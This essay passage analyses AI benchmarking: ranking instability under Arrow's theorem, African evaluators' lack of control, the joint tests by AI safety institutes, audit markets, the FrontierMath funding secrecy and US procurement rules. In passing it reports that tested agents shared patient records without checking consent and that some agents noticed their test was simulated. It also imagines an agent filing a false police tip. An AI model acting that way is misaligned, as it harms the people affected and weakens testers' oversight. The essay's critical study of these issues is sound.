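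Many of the critics' objections concern those other uses. In Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face software, Microsoft's program ranked first both overall and for darker-skinned women, but it misclassified a fifth of those women, a harm the ranking did not show. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found something similar for translation. Three ways of scoring gave nearly the same order of models, and all three showed performance collapsing in languages with little online text.

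We also can't learn about untested harms from a stable ranking of image classifiers. For example, we can't tell from a classifier's rank whether the people who labelled its training pictures earned a living wage. ImageNot used no human labellers, but its pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that turned out to contain child sexual abuse. Salaudeen and Hardt used automatic filters to avoid those images. When researchers have compared tests of harm, rankings on one test often failed to carry over to another, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found for privacy.

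*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Hardt's group has also concluded that collecting one label per item is the best way to rank models when labellers are unreliable. This makes sense for pictures of dogs, where the money saved on second labels can pay for more labelled pictures. But when a joke offends one group and amuses another, a single label would hide the disagreement that the benchmark designer needs to know about.

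### Why diverse tests give unstable rankings

Hardt does not extend the defence to modern language-model benchmarks that combine many different tests. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain why by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. They start from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It applies to rules that use only each test's ranking of the models and ignore the scores. If there are at least three models, and the rule must produce a consistent order from any possible set of rankings, it can't meet all of these conditions:

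- No single test always decides the result.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, so adding a third model can't reverse it.

Benchmarks that average ranks usually break the last condition. In the running example, Y is first in two of the three languages, so its average rank is 1.33 and X's is 1.67. If two more models join, both worse than X in every language but better than Y in English, Y's average rank becomes 2 while X's stays at 1.67. X now ranks above Y, although neither model's scores have changed.

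| | English | Hindi | Kiswahili | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1.67 |
| Model Y | 4th | 1st | 1st | 2.00 |
| First newcomer | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 2.67 |
| Second newcomer | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 3.67 |

Adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others, even though their answers have not changed. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real results in *Beyond Arrow*. They ranked language models by accuracy, speed and output length on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and a reversal was possible in 44 of them.

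Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, since adding other models doesn't change X's or Y's average. But the result depends on the weights, including some that nobody chose. Suppose the Kiswahili test is multiple choice with four options, and translation errors make 40% of its reference answers random. X's score falls from 50 to 40 and Y's from 74 to about 54, so Y's lead shrinks from 24 points to about 14. The errors therefore reduce the test's influence on the difference between the two models' averages by 40%.

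Zhang and Hardt used this effect to measure how fragile rankings are. For each benchmark that averages scores, they searched for the mixture of random labels that would change the overall ranking most without changing the order of the models on any single test. They also measured diversity, which is 0 if all the tests rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests with a diversity of 0.13, the worst mixture they found reversed 12% of all pairs of models. On OpenLLM, which combined mathematics, science and common sense and had a diversity of 0.82, the worst mixture they found reversed 54%.

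Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and this kind of sensitivity was 0.96, or 0.77 when Zhang and Hardt measured the furthest that any one model moved. For eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. These correlations describe existing benchmarks and, unlike Arrow's theorem, are not mathematically necessary. The search also looks for the worst case, so ordinary errors would usually change the rankings less.

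### What a designer pays for adding groups

In this research, "diversity" means disagreement between tests, so adding languages does not always make a ranking less stable. If models rank in the same order in Danish as in English, adding Danish does not affect the ranking. Romanou and colleagues found that the rankings in most languages were close to the overall ranking. Those in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe matched it least, so adding languages like these would probably reduce stability the most.

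Calling the changes "irrelevant" can also mislead. Adding random labels to a test has the same effect on the ranking as lowering its weight, and the weight of Kiswahili matters to people who speak it. A ranking based on English alone would be stable and would always put X first, even though that is wrong for anyone who writes in Hindi or Kiswahili. When diverse tests make a ranking sensitive to weights, that sensitivity shows a conflict between groups' interests that a narrower benchmark would hide.

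This does add work for the designer. Each new group needs enough questions for a reliable score, and someone has to defend the weights. Publishing the point at which the winner changes can make the weights easier to defend. If Hindi keeps three times the weight of Kiswahili, X wins only when English gets more than about 66% of the total. A buyer then needs to decide only whether English deserves more than that. Designers can check for such problems before publishing with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that measures a benchmark's diversity and sensitivity.

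Sometimes the designer should give up on a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest comparing models in pairs and counting the criteria on which each does better, which prevents a new model from reversing the order of two existing ones. But the results can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This never happened in their tests with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, about 19% of the comparisons had no consistent order. They did not test measures of harm, but these could create the same kind of conflict, since a model that refuses many requests could easily do well on safety and badly on usefulness. If there is a circle, they advise checking whether one model still beats all the others, and otherwise publishing a shortlist.

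A shortlist can still leave people out. Suppose 60% of users like models A, B and C, and the other 40% like D, E and F. If a leaderboard puts the majority's three favourites on top, users in the minority will like none of the top three. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses voting theory to give large groups a fair share of the top places. In this case, a top three of A, B and D would include at least one model each user likes, but it would rank D above C even though most users prefer C.

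## Who runs the test

A designer can choose the harms a benchmark measures, its reference answers and its weights without running it. Running it takes computers, money and access to the models, and whoever supplies these can stop the test. A team that wrote every question may therefore be unable to run the benchmark again when the next model comes out.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore separate contributing to an evaluation from controlling it. They ask about four aspects of an evaluator's position:

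- Power has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what the test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money that the test needs.
- Access means the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the models or only reads the outputs.
- Adequacy means that the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is supposed to inform.
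- Independence means that the evaluator can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and carry on over time without anyone's approval.

Design authority can cover the content of a test or its whole framework. A teacher who sends ten questions to a national exam board has some authority over the content, but the board sets the syllabus and marking scheme.

### Twelve African projects

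Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users, and found twelve with enough public documentation to study. Three researchers judged each project separately and then settled their disagreements. The table shows eight of the twelve.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
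|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound study in five countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Partly Kenyan | External | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African-led | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM (a small language model) | African-led | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African-led | African-led | High |
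| SAfriSenti (the mood of tweets in five languages) | African-led | African-led | High |

In the ultrasound study, hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients. Ten co-authors from African institutions are credited with collecting the images, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. They trained the model on one ordinary graphics card, so the need for expensive hardware can't explain why the work was divided this way. Adan and colleagues call this arrangement extractive collaboration.

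Masakhane, a community of African researchers, created Uhura by translating two English benchmarks into six African languages, and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team could see only the models' outputs, and either company could have ended the team's access.

The two projects with high independence were cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for the roughly 20 hours it needed on high-end graphics processors. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti had no outside funding. They labelled more than 115,000 tweets with help from volunteers, using their own computers and some paid cloud services.

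Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link with infrastructure, but the definitions go further and rule out a "high" score for any team with design authority alone. On their scale, a project is partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. High independence also requires control of running the test.

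All twelve projects ran on resources that would end with the project, and none of the five teams that benchmarked models' abilities reported securing computing power beyond that point. Such a team can publish a good study of one model but may be unable to check whether the next version is better.

Some of the difference in independence also comes from what each team chose to test. Sunbird trained its own speech models, while Uhura tested commercial chatbots. A German university that tested the same chatbots with free credits would depend on OpenAI just as much as Masakhane did. Only a comparison with richer countries could show whether the pattern is specific to Africa.

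### Who did what in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues found such a comparison in three joint tests, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025 by a network of government bodies, most of them called AI safety institutes. If lack of money were the whole explanation, the institutes of rich countries would both design tests and run them. For each institute, the table counts the exercises in which it had a documented role in designing tests and those in which it had a documented role in running them.

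| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

National income does not explain these roles. Canada is rich but has no documented part in running models. Its institute translated prompts, judged answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya's institute did for Kiswahili. The EU AI Office ran models but did not design anything.

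According to Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Japan may be an exception in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that did not run models, but *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names it as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore. The exercise's own report names only Singapore and Britain as leaders of its two strands.

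The records also can't show why an institute did not run models. Canada and Kenya may each have preferred to specialise in languages. Reports probably describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some work may have gone unrecorded.

### Kenya's part

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models. They reported that it did much better in English than in Kiswahili or Yoruba. The report mentions no African role in that analysis.

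Kenya took part in the second exercise, which tested whether two models resisted harmful requests in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests, wrote the guide for judging answers and led the analysis. Kenya's staff judged the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the report. Anyone could download both models' weights, so Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission to run them, though it would have needed the computers.

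The Kenyan readers noticed that models sometimes warned against a crime and then explained part of how to commit it. They also caught mistakes by the AI model that Singapore used as an automatic judge. One reply began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge marked it as not a refusal.

Kenya did more in the third exercise, which tested agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for the agents to use. Adan and colleagues count Kenya as one of only two institutes outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Kenya also translated material into Kiswahili, judged the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests.

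Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. Four institutes contributed to the design without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one with no record of running models. Ten of the 156 tasks each agent faced in each language were Kenya's, so passing all ten rather than failing them would raise an agent's score by only 6.4 percentage points.

Kenya had more influence on the Kiswahili results than this suggests. Seah and colleagues calculated the published pass rates from human judgments, so Kenyan staff decided whether each Kiswahili answer passed, though they followed Singapore's guide. The larger of the two agents passed 51% of the tasks and the smaller one 20%. The Kenyan analysts criticised the larger agent for sharing patient records for "research purposes" without checking who had asked or whether the patients had agreed. They wanted models to follow the region's own norms about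 sensitive data.

### Where automatic scoring failed

The third exercise used two AI judges, one of which officially supported only English. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, with a disagreement rate of about 40% in Kiswahili. In a typical disagreement, an agent started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent because it had started the task, while the AI judge passed it because it hadn't finished.

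Adan and colleagues point out that the automatic scoring worked worst in the languages of people who had little control over it. Two of the three languages are Indian, but no Indian institution took part, so the people most likely to notice a bad score in Telugu had no say in choosing the automatic scorer.

In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Vij and colleagues do not list Kiswahili among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%. The two exercises used different tasks and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But control over the test did not prevent poor scoring in Japanese. Adan and colleagues also do not claim that lack of control caused the failures in the other languages.

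There is also a good reason to let one institute run everything, because if ten institutes each used their own software, a gap between Kiswahili and Farsi results might come from the software instead of the model. But running the same test twice, in separately built environments, can reveal this problem. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the institutes of Singapore and South Korea agreed on the main features of a test and then each built an environment for it. This let them check whether the environment changed the findings, and gave both institutes experience of building one.

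Kenya could take Korea's place in a future test of this kind. Similarly, Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead the testing of at least one category of harm, including the scoring.

### The paradox of participation

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, uses "paradox of participation" for arrangements that include more people but leave control of resources, agendas and decisions with those who already had it. Png, who co-wrote the 2020 decolonial paper, was writing about how governments and international bodies make rules for AI. They can invite delegates from more countries, and publicise the numbers, without letting the delegates change the agenda. Adan and colleagues see the same paradox in Kenya's position.

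In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizens' involvement in American planning, described participation without a transfer of power as "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies her criticism to AI and adds the colonial precedent of British administrators in 1920s Africa, who governed through local chiefs and so made colonial rule look like local participation.

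The number of people who work on a dataset is a poor measure of their influence over it. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped check ImageNet's pictures, but they had practically no say in the dataset's overall direction.

Isaac and Mohamed recommended citizens' juries and similar methods in 2020. In their 2022 paper, they and their co-authors still support participation but warn about "participation-washing", in which organisations use the word "participation" to make decisions look more democratic than they are. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the charge that designers benefit at participants' expense and that the process manufactures consent for undemocratic decisions.

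*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) surveyed projects and found that most consulted people about particular parts of a system without letting them make decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) reports that of 80 projects, ten involved the people affected in setting the scope and purpose, and three involved them throughout. Practical limits were part of the reason. Researchers who couldn't reach the people affected sometimes used stand-ins, or built algorithms to work out what those people would prefer.

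Defenders of partial inclusion can reply with good evidence from the joint tests. Kenya began by judging answers and was writing tasks about five months later, which brought East African concerns about fraud into an international test. Without Kenya's readers, the Kiswahili results would have come from AI judges that were often wrong. Participants also changed the rules when their discussions during the second exercise led to a new "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither verdict.

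Canada's institute found a different kind of mistake. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been wrong there. Even people who only read the answers can discover that a question makes no sense where they live.

Arnstein's description is too harsh for Kenya's case, because participation did change what the institutes tested. But the critics are right about what happens next, since nothing in the public record suggests that Kenya could repeat the test on its own if the other institutes lost interest in Kiswahili.

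### Missing demand or missing control

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), from the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, argues instead that poorer countries have too few evaluations mainly because auditors lack paying clients there. Auditors learn their trade when someone hires them, and hardly anyone who funds AI in the Global South requires an independent audit. The paper compares this with American financial auditing, which grew into an industry after securities laws in the 1930s created work for it.

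They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The count depends on definitions. A Chilean laboratory has assessed more than a dozen systems, and Eticas has itself assessed thirteen in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, so counting each of these separately would push the total above twenty. Even forty would be very few, given that researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

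Eticas has a financial interest in this argument because its commercial arm sells audits, but its evidence that audits are feasible is still fairly strong. Small teams carried out the thirteen assessments on modest budgets, with developers who willingly shared code and data, and found problems worth fixing in every system. One system was a Ugandan program for estimating coffee harvests, whose makers needed to balance the numbers of men and women in the data and remove farmers' names before publishing it.

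Buyers rarely ask for this kind of evidence. Brian Gillo, in an opinion piece for the Global Center on AI Governance, imagines a Kenyan farmer whom a credit program marks as high risk because the family's land has no formal title. A loan officer who knows the farmer's repayment history overrides the score. Gillo argues that buyers should ask for evidence from settings like the farmer's before they choose a program. The joint tests would not supply that evidence, because they cover general-purpose models in simulated tasks, not the particular programs lenders use.

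The Eticas paper's explanation fits its most troubling case less well. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a program that scored children in a Latin American country for risk, using data on 3.9 million of them. The institution that funded the program asked for the audit, and Eticas got broad access to the data. The program's developers reported a 0.94 probability that it would rank a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family above one who was not.

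About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated from their families. The program flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores and caught 73% of the separations. Out of 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who were separated. It would miss the other 81 and flag 4,781 children who were not separated. The developers chose separation as the outcome because it was the easiest to predict, although many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without being taken from their families. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

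A client had paid for that audit and capable auditors had carried it out, but they lacked the right to publish, which is part of independence in Adan and colleagues' framework. Lack of access can also be an obstacle. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it.

A legal requirement may not be enough either. New York City required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. They want funders to require publication in contracts before anyone knows the findings, so their own remedy is partly about who controls publication.

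Missing demand better explains why so few audits exist. Control explains more about what happens to an evaluation once someone has paid for it. In the joint tests, for example, governments supplied the money, but Kenya still depended on Singapore's platform. Demand alone could even reproduce the pattern Adan and colleagues describe. If every funder required an audit, much of the work would probably go to firms in rich countries, since Britain alone has 524 companies selling AI assurance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this danger and say the ability to evaluate must be built and held where the systems operate.

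### Harm from the test itself

Running a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. If a company tests an agent with live internet access, the agent might send a police website a false tip about a murder. Detectives could waste hours on it, and an innocent person could come under suspicion. Seah and colleagues used simulated tools partly to avoid such accidents, but some of their agents noticed the simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave elsewhere. Testers can therefore learn more from a more realistic test, while outsiders may face more risk. The testers can weigh that risk against what they hope to learn, but the people who run or rely on a website usually don't know about the test. Voters in Kenya and Nigeria likewise had no say in earlier trials of election tools. Testers can't ask everyone an agent might affect, but they can limit the agent to simulated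 sites and real ones whose owners have agreed.

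## What a published score does

A published score affects people more slowly than a test on live websites, which can harm strangers within hours, but it reaches more of them. When GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, headlines compared it with human lawyers, although practising law takes more than passing an exam. Abdu and Jacobs note in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) that evaluations now serve as advertising, as a way of governing AI and as evidence for or against new laws. The companies that sell the models are among the main designers of these tests.

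### From a score to the next model

A developer whose model tops a leaderboard gains downloads, citations, customers and public trust, so its rivals try to beat it on the same test. Branford and Kraft argue that this competition affects the data used to train later models, because data is expensive and developers collect whatever raises the score.

Suppose 98% of a benchmark's questions are in English and 2% are in Kiswahili. For the same money, a developer can improve its model's accuracy by 1 point in English or by 20 points in Kiswahili. The English data would raise the overall score by 0.98 points and the Kiswahili data by 0.40, so a developer who wants the highest score buys the English data. Kiswahili would have to make up almost 5% of the questions before the Kiswahili data raised the score more. Kiswahili speakers get a worse model than they could have had, even though the developer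 doesn't dislike them.

Developers can also raise a score without improving the product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models in 2025 "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different tests. Deshmukh (2026) adds in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that Meta entered a specially tuned version in Chatbot Arena and that the public version reportedly did worse. A company that chose Llama 4 for its rank would have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

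### Four faces of oppression

Branford and Kraft call this system unjust, drawing on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In 1990 Young distinguished oppression, which keeps people from developing and using their abilities, from domination, which shuts them out of decisions that govern them. She described five "faces" of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Branford and Kraft find all of them except violence in benchmarking.

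Exploitation is a steady transfer of the benefits of one group's work to another. Underpaid raters are the obvious example. Branford and Kraft add researchers at universities and small companies, who use public benchmarks to improve methods that only a rich company can afford to turn into a huge commercial model. They also cite the complaint that companies use volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena to improve their own products. The case is much stronger for the raters than for the researchers, because universities also get a lot from companies, including free models and datasets, and Branford and Kraft do not work out who gains more.

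Marginalisation means exclusion from useful participation. A team working on Kiswahili speech may do excellent research that no famous leaderboard records, and a team without expensive computers can't compete on the main leaderboards. Branford and Kraft call the high cost of some research a self-fulfilling prophecy, because benchmarks encourage a narrow idea of what counts as an advance. Sunbird AI's low-cost speech study in Uganda suggests they have a point. But some worthwhile goals do need huge models, which would still be expensive under a new scoring rule.

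Powerlessness means taking part without authority over the terms. Raters fit this description because the client decides what counts as a good label. Branford and Kraft extend it to researchers, who, like athletes, play by other people's rules, and to users, who must take scores at face value. The claim about users is too strong for professional buyers. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes interviews with practitioners. Those in product and policy work often judged benchmarks, including ones built in-house for the task, inadequate for important decisions.

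Cultural imperialism makes a dominant group's outlook the norm, so that everyone else's looks like a deviation. This charge is the best supported of the four. Many researchers came to treat Jigsaw's toxicity classifier as the standard measure, and developers still translate an exam full of American questions to test models in other languages. Branford and Kraft add that people who build a local test often have to show results on a recognised benchmark before others in the field take notice.

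### Are well-paid researchers oppressed?

Branford and Kraft could argue that an AI researcher with a good salary can still be oppressed, because oppression in Young's sense is not about income. A rich Black surgeon whom patients mistake for a porter, for example, suffers from cultural imperialism. It still seems odd to call well-paid researchers oppressed, and Branford and Kraft concede that these researchers look like the "professionals" whom Young contrasted with the powerless.

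But the surgeon can't escape the prejudice by changing jobs, while a researcher can often change topic or employer. Young was writing mainly about social groups, such as women and Black Americans, rather than people who do badly in a competition. Novelists also compete for prizes under rules they did not write. If that were enough for oppression, almost everyone would count as oppressed, and the word would no longer distinguish the raters from anyone else.

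Domination describes the researchers' position better. They have little say in what their field rewards, and that is a fair complaint even if they are well paid. Branford and Kraft leave domination aside because they think proving it would require a long account of the industry's political influence. It would be easier to make a narrower case by showing who decides which benchmarks the main conferences and funders recognise.

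### Injustice without a culprit

Most researchers, on this account, have done nothing wrong. Branford and Kraft rely on Young's later idea of structural injustice, in which harm results from many people acting acceptably, like the developer who bought the English data. They also use the philosopher Maeve McKeown's division of structural injustice into three kinds:

- Pure: the harm follows from ordinary, well-meant behaviour, and no one is exploiting the situation.
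- Avoidable: powerful agents could change the structure but fail to. McKeown's example is homelessness in rich countries.
- Deliberate: powerful agents maintain the structure for their own gain, as when multinational companies press governments to keep garment workers' wages low.

Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as avoidable.

The economist Friedrich Hayek rejected this way of thinking. He argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust, so a market outcome that nobody intended may be unfortunate but can't be an injustice. Someone who agrees with Hayek can still accept much of the argument about benchmarks. Once a company learns that its favourite test leads it to neglect Kiswahili speakers, carrying on is a decision that people can judge as just or unjust. The disagreement is mainly about whether the neglect was unjust before anyone knew about it.

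Whether the harm is avoidable is partly a factual question. Developers have some freedom to choose which benchmarks they report, since their 2025 launch announcements had few in common. This variety also suggests that the field is less tied to a few standard benchmarks than Branford and Kraft imply. A developer could feature a Kiswahili test, but if it acted alone it might lose customers to a rival that still advertised its mathematics scores. Large buyers and regulators could change what every developer reports, so they share the responsibility.

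### Do high scores feed a myth?

Branford and Kraft also write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public into thinking AI is becoming human-like and make outsiders feel they can't understand it. They want people to be sceptical of claims about near-human reasoning because the companies that make these claims stand to profit.

In mathematics, this argument was out of date within months of the paper's appearance in August 2026. By the end of the year, AI systems had solved open problems, including some famous ones. An open problem has no answer key that could leak into training data, and mathematicians or proof-checking software can verify the solution. The earlier rise in mathematics scores was therefore evidence of a real ability, even if some scores were inflated. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but does not make them false.

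Benchmark makers can also be more careful than the paper suggests. It says the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, claim that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance. But the sentence it quotes limits the claim to closed-ended questions with verifiable answers.

Part of the scepticism is still justified. A proof doesn't show that a model reasons as people do, and skill in mathematics is weak evidence that it gives good legal advice in Shona. The mathematical results also fit the paper's account of how scores steer research. Mathematics was the most common subject among developers' favourite benchmarks in 2025, and a year later some of AI's most striking successes were in mathematics. But the benchmarks may not have caused those successes. Mathematics also suits training, because software can check huge numbers of answers.

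### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, hired expert mathematicians to write the difficult problems in a benchmark called FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the model's FrontierMath score to present it as a breakthrough. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 release. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems.

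Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, so their claim that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of evaluation goes too far. But readers of the announcement needed to know who had paid for the test, and they had no way to find out. Later successes in mathematics can't show that o3's score was accurate.

Someone has to pay experts to write hard problems, and developers have the money and a reason to spend it. Medicine has a similar problem because drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. It deals with this partly by requiring companies to register trials and disclose funding. Benchmark makers could likewise name their funders from the start, put any promise about training in writing, and keep some problems hidden from the funder.

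A developer can gain a similar advantage for free by choosing which existing tests to report. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, its V4 model looked roughly level with leading American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, found that V4 was behind on other benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop any that gave unwelcome results. Committing in advance does not make the choice of tests neutral, and a government body has its own interests.

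### A compass or a certificate

Koyejo thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks often talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. Researchers use a benchmark to see whether a change has made a model better, while outsiders use it to judge whether a system is good enough to trust. Researchers can work with unreliable scores if the benchmark still ranks models correctly, as it did when ImageNet models were tested on new pictures. Outsiders need the score itself to be meaningful. Michael Scriven drew a similar distinction in 1967 between formative evaluation, which helps to improve a thing, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished result.

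Who is harmed by a mistaken score usually depends on how the score is used. A laboratory that uses one to guide development may waste a round of training. If the score is used to certify a system, an unready system can reach patients or benefit claimants who had no part in the test. A company can try a model on a small scale before committing to it, but a regulator often has to set requirements before anyone has used the system, while developers tune their models to whatever test the rules specify.

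The distinction between guiding research and persuading others helps explain what went wrong with FrontierMath. OpenAI's researchers could have used the benchmark to guide their work no matter who paid for it, provided they kept the problems out of training. The secrecy about its funding mattered once OpenAI used the score to persuade other people.

Koyejo accepts that a bad benchmark can send a whole field "up the wrong hill", but argues that it can harm users only through a later decision to release a product. This answers part of the case against benchmarks, but a release decision can't protect people for whom nobody built a product. If developers spend ten years following a benchmark that rewards English, Kiswahili speakers lose products that might have been built for them, and no check before release can restore that loss.

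### The EU's accuracy rule

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but Article 15 doesn't specify a benchmark or a numerical threshold. Providers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

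Measuring accuracy also involves political choices, though it sounds less political than neutrality. A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group, as it did in the audit of face software. The Act asks for results on particular groups "when appropriate", so someone has to decide when that is.

Companies' own tests may fill the gaps that such rules leave. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations are replacing formal standards, which experts agree on and a recognised body usually approves. A company's benchmark can look as technical as a standard without any such agreement behind it. This moves decisions away from specialists in civil rights or consumer protection and towards AI specialists.

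### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has been more explicit about values. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

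The order's complaint about an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders is reasonable. People who wanted a picture of a Viking got one shaped by the developer's views on representation. Kalluri also objected to a few powerful institutions making choices for everyone else, though from a very different political position.

But the order also involves a political judgment. Its definition of DEI includes things that almost everyone opposes, such as distorting facts about race, but also the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists use to explain their evidence. Suppose a user asks why an American health-care algorithm turned Black patients away from extra care more often than white patients. An answer that mentioned systemic racism might pass a test for truth-seeking but fail one for dogma, so whoever wrote the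 reference answer would have to decide whether to mention it.

That December, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance that repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". All vendors must supply basic documents, including a summary of the model that often contains benchmark scores. Agencies that need more assurance can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and details of any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The guidance does not require a specific benchmark or set a pass mark, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

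The guidance suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask for a poem praising a Democratic president and another praising a Republican one, then check whether the model treats the two requests alike. This works well for poems, but if one prompt asks for evidence that humans are warming the climate and the other asks for evidence that they aren't, a truthful model should not answer both with equal confidence.

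A vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. Because the rules are vague and the bill could be large, vendors have a reason to avoid anything officials might dislike.

The wording has continued to change. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The agency asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective, but the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. Later that month the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on the original principles and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, according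 to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### Counting party narratives

American officials also test Chinese models for political content. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site i-HLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one model, DeepSeek V3.1, echoed such narratives in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% of its answers in English, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

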